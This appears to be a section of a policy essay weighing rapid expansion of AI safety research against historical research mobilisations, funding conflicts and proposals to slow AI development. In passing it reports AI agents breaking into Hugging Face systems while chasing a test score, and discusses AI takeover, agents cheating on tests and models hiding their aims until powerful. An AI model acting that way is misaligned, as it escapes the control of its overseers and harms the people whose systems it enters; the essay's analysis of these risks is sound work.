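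For one large programme, the most workable choice is probably a portfolio with a separate panel for each conception of safety. The programme's leaders would still have to judge whose view is likely to be right when dividing money among the panels, but they would not have to rank a bias audit against a theorem about debate. Each panel could set targets that its own researchers accept. Panels could also publish the proposals they reject, with the applicants' permission, so that other funders could see which work lacked funding.

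## The arguments for and against rapid growth, tested on the cases

The table compares the earlier mobilisations with the recent attempts to expand AI safety research.

| Case | Goal and test of success | Knowledge at the start | Source of staff | Researchers among them | Growth | Authority | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation Laboratory | Radar that finds ships and aircraft; field trials | Known physics and a working British device | Universities and companies | Many, with technicians and support staff | About 20 people to nearly 4,000 in under five years | OSRD, which answered to the President | Work on more than 100 radar systems |
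| Manhattan Project | An atomic bomb; a test explosion | Rough theory and five possible methods | Universities, companies, unions, the Army | Under 2% worked at Los Alamos | Almost nobody to 125,000 people in 22 months | The Army, with top priority for labour | A successful test in July 1945 |
| Apollo | A Moon landing within the decade | Known physics, untried engineering | Existing agencies and contractors | About a fifth were scientists or engineers | 54% a year across NASA, 1960–65 | A civilian agency with presidential backing | A landing in July 1969 |
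| National Cancer Act | A cure | Little understanding of the disease | Biomedical scientists | High share | Budget up at least 17% a year for a decade, before inflation | Grants only | No general cure; better drugs decades later |
| NIH doubling | More research; no single test | A large, mature field | Students and postdocs, many from abroad | High share | Twice the budget in five years | Grants only | No visible jump in papers; fewer applicants succeeded |
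| Superalignment | Aligning superintelligence in four years; no agreed test | A plan that needed better models | OpenAI staff and new recruits | Nearly all | About 20 people to about 25 | A company's promise | Closed after ten months |
| Anthropic's security effort | Stronger defences; conditions for each team | Mostly known engineering | The company's product engineers | Few | About 150 people in one spring | Management orders | Most teams finished by early summer; some weaknesses remained |
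| Alignment Project | New ideas on two problems; no single test | Open problems | Academics and others, by open call | Nearly all | £15m to £27m in seven months | Grants only | 60 projects; a second round now unlikely |
| MATS | Trained researchers; jobs in the field | Mentors' existing research programmes | Newcomers, by open call | Nearly all | 120 fellows in its largest cohort | None after the fellowship | 80% of earlier alumni work in the field |
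| Resolution | Confidence in a system before training; no agreed test | No adequate theory of neural networks | Senior researchers, many already in the field | Most | Nobody to almost 30 people in two months | None over AI companies | Too early to judge |

The Radiation Laboratory, the Manhattan Project and Apollo grew fastest. Everyone could tell when they had met their goals, and they had strong political backing and existing laboratories and companies to draw on. Much of their growth was in building, testing and operating equipment. AI safety has plenty of applicants and may soon have plenty of money, but its researchers disagree about what success would look like, its funders cannot give orders to AI companies, and it has few jobs for people who neither do research nor supervise it. Some parts of the field are more like the three earlier projects. Anthropic's security effort, for example,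 had clear tests and managers who could reassign people.

### The argument for growing quickly

The argument for rapid growth rests on four claims:

1. AI may become dangerous within a few years.
2. The present effort is too small for a danger of this size.
3. More people and money would produce more useful research.
4. That research would arrive in time to help.

Several prominent people in AI think the danger is close. Paul Christiano said in the Hinton Lectures of November 2026, which he and Wiblin republished for 80,000 Hours, that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years and a meaningful risk within six to twelve months. By a takeover he meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals and even a president could not stop them. He acknowledged that these were personal judgements. In a survey by Grace and colleagues (2024), cited by the blog Noahpinion, AI researchers'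 median estimate of the chance of human extinction or something similarly bad was 5 to 10%. The average was 15 to 20%, so a minority must have given much higher figures.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is more direct evidence, because it showed that AI agents may break into real computers while trying to do well on a test. Such a break-in is still far from taking over a country, but the first claim requires only a modest probability, which the evidence supports. A very early date would weaken the case for growth, since people hired in 2027 could contribute little before 2028.

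Lee argues in *The AI Belief-Consistency Letter* that the present effort is too small, comparing US military spending of $800bn with about $0.1bn for AI safety. Lee says that anyone content with this ratio of 8,000 to one must believe that AI is 8,000 times less dangerous than military threats. Lee translates this into a chance of less than 0.001% that AI kills a tenth of humanity by 2100, whereas the median AI expert puts it at 5 to 12%. The AI safety figure is old, and Coefficient Giving's published safety grants for 2025 alone were four times as large, which lowers the ratio to at most 2,000 to one.

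The comparison also depends on how much the spending reduces each risk. Suppose raising spending *S* on a risk *R* by 1% reduces the risk by *k*%. The next dollar then removes *k* × *R* / *S* of risk, and two budgets are in balance when this amount is the same for both. Lee's argument depends on *k* being about the same for AI as for defence. One reader objected that nobody knows what to buy, writing that "concrete plans translate into a budget". Lee replied that an army facing a new weapon it could not stop would still spend heavily to look for a defence.

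Even if *k* were a hundred times smaller for AI, AI safety should get $8bn a year, assuming the two risks are equal and the military budget is about right. That is twenty times Coefficient's 2025 grants, so the second claim is probably true even on fairly pessimistic assumptions. It does not follow that the field could use $8bn next year.

The evidence for the third claim varies with the kind of work. Nuclear physicists with no background in radar were testing sets within months, because a trial quickly showed whether a set worked. Basic cancer research also produced benefits, but slowly and in ways that the Act's supporters had not promised. The NIH doubling is a worse precedent, because it added $13bn a year without a visible jump in papers. In AI safety, Anthropic's automated researchers improved scores on all ten faults they worked on, so more effort seems to produce results where good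 benchmarks exist. There is no similar evidence for problems that lack a trusted test.

Whether results would arrive in time depends partly on the kind of work. Engineers can strengthen a company's security or build a monitoring tool within months. A new theory may take decades to become useful, as oncogene research did. Newcomers also need years before they can supervise others. The case for rapid growth is therefore strongest where experienced people can start work at once on problems with clear tests.

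### Work that must happen in order

In *A note about differential technological development*, Soares (2022) argues that adding people cannot speed up some alignment research, because each step depends on understanding gained in the one before. He imagines that alignment needs 1,000 person-years of work, of which 900 divide into separate five-year pieces that 180 people could finish in five years. The other 100 form four pieces that each take one person 25 years. The whole project would therefore take 25 years with either 184 people or 1,840. If dangerous AI were 26 years away, anything that brought it two years closer would be fatal, even if it helped to finish all the work that can be divided.

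A standard formula from computing, Amdahl's law, gives the limit more generally. If a share *s* of a project's present duration is sequential and the rest divides perfectly, multiplying the staff by *n* speeds the project up by a factor of

1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*) / *n*)

| Sequential share of the project | Speed-up with twice the staff | With ten times the staff | With unlimited staff |
|---|---|---|---|
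| 0% | 2.0 | 10 | No limit |
| 10% | 1.8 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 30% | 1.5 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 |

If 30% of the work must be done in sequence, ten times the staff would finish a ten-year project in 3.7 years, or about 2.7 times as fast. This is an upper limit, because the calculation assumes that newcomers are as good as existing staff and that nobody spends time training or coordinating them.

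No one has measured *s* for AI safety, and it surely varies between subjects. Soares thinks that research on the behaviour of existing models is easy to split among many people, but that the search for the right concepts for a theory of minds is not. One reader replied that engineering is much easier to split up than mathematics, citing rapid wartime advances. A second reader answered that alignment is not yet an engineering problem, because researchers do not know what a solution would involve even in principle.

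The wartime record supports both sides. The Manhattan Project saved time by pursuing five ways of making bomb material at once, but OSRD's chemists failed to synthesise penicillin in time despite urgency and money. The outcomes differed mainly because of how much people already knew. Readers of Soares's post suggested that a complete theory might be unnecessary if each aligned system could help align the next.

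More theorists can also try more ideas, even if they can't finish any one idea sooner. How much this helps depends on how much the ideas differ in value. If their values follow a power law with exponent *α*, the expected value of the best of *n* ideas grows roughly as *n* to the power 1/*α*. A lower *α* means that a few ideas are worth far more than the rest. Ten times as many ideas would make the best one about seven times as valuable if *α* is 1.2, but only about twice as valuable if *α* is 3. A funder who expects most of the value to come from rare breakthroughs therefore has good reason to support many theorists, provided each has the years their idea needs.

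AI systems that do research would face the same limit. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a robot factory whose managers want to double its productivity. No number of engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they would have to try each improvement and see the result before designing the next. Copies of an AI system are easier to coordinate than people, since they can start with the same knowledge and share all their records. But they also share biases, and Trammell suspects that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

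Trammell proposes giving the same well-defined problem to larger and larger groups of AI agents and measuring when the extra agents stop helping. A safety funder could run this experiment on sycophancy, or another fault that has good benchmarks, before paying for a pipeline thirty times larger. When work has to be done in sequence, a larger budget later cannot make up for lost years, so a funder who thinks theory may be necessary should start supporting it now, even with a small group.

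### What happens when researchers change subject

Rapid growth would depend on people moving in from other fields. The working paper *Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology*, whose final version appeared in Nature in 2025, found that the impact of research declines as scientists move further from their past work. In *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (The Unjournal, 2025), the evaluator praised the data but thought the paper had not sufficiently explored the benefits of changing subject, and suggested other explanations for the pattern, such as the timing of rewards and changes in what journals prefer.

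*The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found that the penalty for changing discipline starts as early as the doctorate. People who apply outside their previous discipline are less likely to get in, and those who enrol are less likely to graduate and no more likely to produce exceptional work. But a reference from someone who publishes in the new discipline seems to remove about three-quarters of the admissions penalty. The evidence for this effect is only suggestive, though it fits what employers told MATS about how much they rely on recommendations from colleagues.

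MATS's admissions formula also gives lower scores to applicants whose experience is in a distant subject. A short trial project with a safety researcher could give them some relevant experience and a reference.

These studies do not show that a safety funder should avoid outsiders. A funder may reasonably accept somewhat weaker work if they think safety research is much more valuable than the scientist's old subject. The penalty is also an average over many kinds of move, and a cryptographer who studies how to verify an agreement about AI changes subject less than a biologist who takes up interpretability.

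Kyle Myers, an economist at Harvard, tried to measure what it costs to persuade established scientists to move to a new topic. *Scientist led or mission oriented* (Myers 2019) describes his study of NIH competitions that set aside $2m to $3m for a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children. To find the effect of winning, he compared scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated budget limits. Winners published more than losers, and their papers were closer to the topic NIH wanted. Both effects faded after four to five years.

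He then used scientists' decisions about whether to enter to estimate how much money they would want in return for changing direction. A scientist would expect about $4m for a 30% change in their work. An earlier version of the study, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), estimated that a change of one standard deviation, "a qualitatively small difference", would cost an extra $1m a year. Money mattered much less than how close the topic was to a scientist's existing work. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1% for similarity had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

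Moving 1,000 established scientists at $4m each would cost $4bn, ten times Coefficient's safety grants for 2025, though most of that money would pay for research. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020), the published version of the study, reports that the added cost of directed research may be more than offset because it attracts more productive scientists.

The Alignment Project's results were more encouraging. Its grants of at most £1m drew hundreds of applications, including some from economists and mathematicians. Research in these subjects usually needs less equipment than a biology laboratory, and applicants to an open call are those most willing to move. Myers's figures may be a better guide to the cost of approaching scientists who have shown no interest. They also suggest that a single grant produces only a temporary change, which is a reason to offer renewals before the first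 grant runs out.

### Large fields and established ideas

A larger field could also make it harder for a new idea to get noticed. Chu and Evans studied 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects for *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (2021). In years when a subject produced more papers, citations went disproportionately to papers that were already famous, and the list of the 50 most-cited papers changed less. The correlation between one year's ranking and the next was 0.25 in a field with 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in one with 100,000.

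They suggest two causes. Readers with too much to read judge new work by how it relates to papers they already know, so researchers learn to stay close to those papers. Also, so many new ideas arrive at once that none holds people's attention long enough to spread.

Chu and Evans also measured how disruptive each paper was, counting a paper as disruptive if later researchers tend to cite it without citing the earlier work it built on. The last column of the table multiplies Chu and Evans's percentages by the number of papers.

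| Papers in the field each year | Disruptive papers | Share among the most disruptive 5% of papers | Number of these highly disruptive papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 49% | 8.8% | 88 |
| 10,000 | 27% | 3.6% | 360 |
| 100,000 | 13% | 0.6% | 600 |

The count of 954 papers on frontier AI safety in 2026 puts the field near the first row, and a tenfold increase would move it to the second. The share of highly disruptive papers would fall by more than half, but their number would quadruple. So even if the pattern applies to AI safety, growth would produce more new ideas, though people would have to read many more papers to find them. The next tenfold increase would bring a much smaller gain.

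Chu and Evans found that field size still had an effect after they accounted for the passage of time, but they could not rule out other causes. It is also unclear whether AI safety should count as its own field or as part of machine learning, which is already enormous. Safety researchers read and cite machine learning papers, so some of the damage may have happened already.

AI agents could make the problem worse because they produce papers quickly and, as in Anthropic's experiment, tend to follow the literature. Chu and Evans recommend that leading journals give space to work outside the canon and employers reward fewer, deeper papers. A safety funder could do the same by judging a group on its best two or three results instead of its total output.

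### Safety work that speeds up AI

Growth in safety research may also help companies build more capable AI, by supplying both ideas and people. Soares rejects the common defence that a project is worthwhile if it advances alignment more than capability. Suppose a project completes a year of safety work that many people could have done in parallel, but brings dangerous AI two months closer. That looks like a good exchange if alignment is delayed by a shortage of such work. But if the delay comes from a problem that must be solved one step after another, the project has taken two months from the time left to solve it and gained nothing that matters.

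Lee uses budgets to argue the opposite. If a campaign added $1bn each to safety and capability spending, safety spending would rise five to ten times from the level Lee gives, while capability spending, which Lee puts at over $200bn, would rise by less than 1%. Both budgets have grown since then, but the imbalance remains. One weakness in this argument is that a dollar of safety research may advance capability more than an average dollar of capability spending does. For example, spending totals would not have reflected the effect of reinforcement learning from human feedback on capability.

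The evidence about people is more reassuring. MATS reports that most of its alumni work in safety or security, and that many of the others would probably have worked in AI without the fellowship. But those alumni found jobs in a small field that was growing steadily. If a much larger programme stopped growing, as NIH did, it could lose many of its trainees to AI companies unless it had matched the number of training places to the number of expected jobs.

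Measuring safety separately from capability, as the *Safetywashing* study recommends, would identify some of the research that helps companies most, but not ideas whose commercial use nobody has yet imagined.

### Money that depends on AI companies

Much of the expected funding comes from fortunes made in AI. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on those companies' valuations. One danger is that the money disappears when share prices fall, and another is that the people who pay for scrutiny lose money when it finds something serious. Evaluators would know about this conflict of interest even if no donor mentioned it. A safety report that cut Anthropic's share price to 10% below the offer price would reduce the value of the company's founders' charitable pledges by about $11bn, nearly 30 times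 Coefficient's safety grants for 2025.

A crash would do less harm if prices fell because AI had stopped improving, since safety research would then be less urgent. But prices could also fall because of competition or a wider financial crisis while the models kept improving, and dismissing researchers would then do the most harm.

These problems are better reasons to arrange the money carefully than to refuse it. Donors can sell shares early and put several years of funding into an organisation they do not control. They can also give up any say over which projects they support, as OpenAI says it did for the Alignment Project. Public money would also help, especially for evaluators whose findings could stop a release. Obernolte and Trahan's draft bill would provide $100m a year for such work, but Congress has not passed it.

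### Whether time is scarcer than staff

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in September 2026 that investment in safety was no longer enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he calls for companies to slow the improvement of their models "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". He thinks that using "even an extra year or two" to advance alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*). He fears that misaligned agents could cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage within six to twelve months. He does not want to stop training models altogether.

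His plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would give a permanent team of outside evaluators the same kind of access its employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of development, with government help where the law makes this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

A slowdown could make a smaller workforce sufficient. Suppose that a project would take ten years with today's staff, that 30% of the work is sequential, and that dangerous systems are three years away. Ten times the staff would finish in 3.7 years, which is too late, and even unlimited staff would only just finish in time. If dangerous systems were delayed by two years, today's staff would still complete only half of the project before they arrived, but 3.5 times the staff would finish it in the five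 years available.

That example assumes all the new staff arrive at once, but in practice a delay also gives more time to recruit. The next table starts with the 600 technical researchers counted in 2025 and adds up the person-years they and their successors would provide. The lower growth rate is the field's own from 2022 to 2025, and the higher is that of NASA and its contractors from 1960 to 1965.

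| Growth in staff | Person-years in three years | Person-years in five years |
|---|---|---|
| 26% a year | 2,300 | 5,000 |
| 54% a year | 2,900 | 8,500 |

Over three years, faster growth adds only 600 person-years, while two more years at the slower rate add 2,700. Doing both adds 6,200, nearly twice the sum of the separate gains, because faster growth adds most of its person-years in the later years. On these figures, a shortage of time limits the work more than a shortage of staff does, but extra time adds more when staff numbers are growing faster.

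Slowing down would itself require more safety staff. If six companies each took ten embedded evaluators, they would need 60 people, equal to a tenth of the technical researchers counted in 2025. An international agreement would also require research on how to check compliance. But a slower pace might free people inside the companies. According to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*, Amodei thinks companies could then put more resources into alignment, interpretability and testing. They could do this quickly, as Anthropic showed when it reassigned 150 engineers.

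Christiano also supports both. Besides a slowdown, he wants transparency, shared safety standards and international coordination, but his main job is leading the Alignment Research Center, which is developing a theoretical approach to alignment as a backup in case today's methods fail. A slowdown would allow more time for this work, and if it succeeded, the companies could use the delay to apply the results.

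How much a delay of a year or two would achieve depends on what alignment needs. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the risk depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see inside it and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls this "the operational excellence theory of alignment" and complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that careful work will make AI turn out well. If Amodei is right, a short delay and more good engineers could achieve a great deal, but two years may be far too short if alignment needs a new theory.

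A donor also has much less control over the time available than over staffing. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported Amodei's proposal but that President Trump rejected it. China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance. The usual objection in the United States is that Chinese companies would overtake American ones during a slowdown. Amodei's answer is to restrict China's access to advanced chips and protect American models from theft. By November he was also proposing legislation. Mowshowitz lists among its principles a speed limit intended to prevent AI systems from fully taking over the work of improving AI.

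Slowing AI development can also harm people. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Expanding safety research does patients no comparable harm. It can also begin without an agreement between governments, so a donor who favours a slowdown still has reason to fund more researchers in the meantime.

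### Those who think the danger is overstated

Many people reject the first claim in the argument for growth. Noahpinion describes the sceptics as an alliance of people who are doubtful by temperament, libertarians who oppose limits on technology, and progressives who think AI does not really work. They ask how a computer program could kill everyone, and Noahpinion answers that it might design a virus. Many biologists doubt this, because they think nobody has enough data to predict how such a virus would behave. Noahpinion advises readers to discount their doubts, since experts in other subjects have repeatedly underestimated AI. That record is a reason for caution about the biologists' forecasts, but it does not supply the missing data. Unlike a mathematical proof, a new virus would probably require experiments on living things.

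Others doubt the motives of those who warn about AI. Alberto notes that some readers took Amodei's September essay as marketing for Anthropic's public listing. Noahpinion argues that the company leaders are sincere, since a slowdown would let competitors catch up. But a limit that applied to everyone could also protect the leading companies. Because these leaders could gain or lose from a slowdown, their interests are a poor guide to whether the warnings are true.

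Earlier programmes give the sceptics some support. The physicists who feared a German bomb were sincere and well informed, but after 1942 they were wrong, and their programme continued anyway. In 1971, some scientists doubted that cancer was ready for a programme like Apollo. They were right to doubt that it would produce a cure, though the research still led to useful drugs.

Sceptics also object that the money could do more good elsewhere. Charities that fight extreme poverty hope for gifts from the same donors, and researchers who study discrimination or unreliable medical software can point to people AI is harming now. A safety programme can partly answer this objection by starting with work that would be worth doing even if no catastrophe were coming, such as improving computer security and building tests that catch AI agents cheating. Sceptics would have much less reason to accept spending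 $160m on a theory of superintelligence, since its value depends almost entirely on the danger they doubt.

A programme's leaders could also say in advance what would make them shrink it. For example, they might agree to cut the budget if several generations of more capable models showed no tendency to deceive or seek power. The tests would have to come from groups using different methods. People who expect a model to hide its aims until it is powerful would not accept even that evidence, so they and the sceptics would need to agree on the tests before anyone saw the results.
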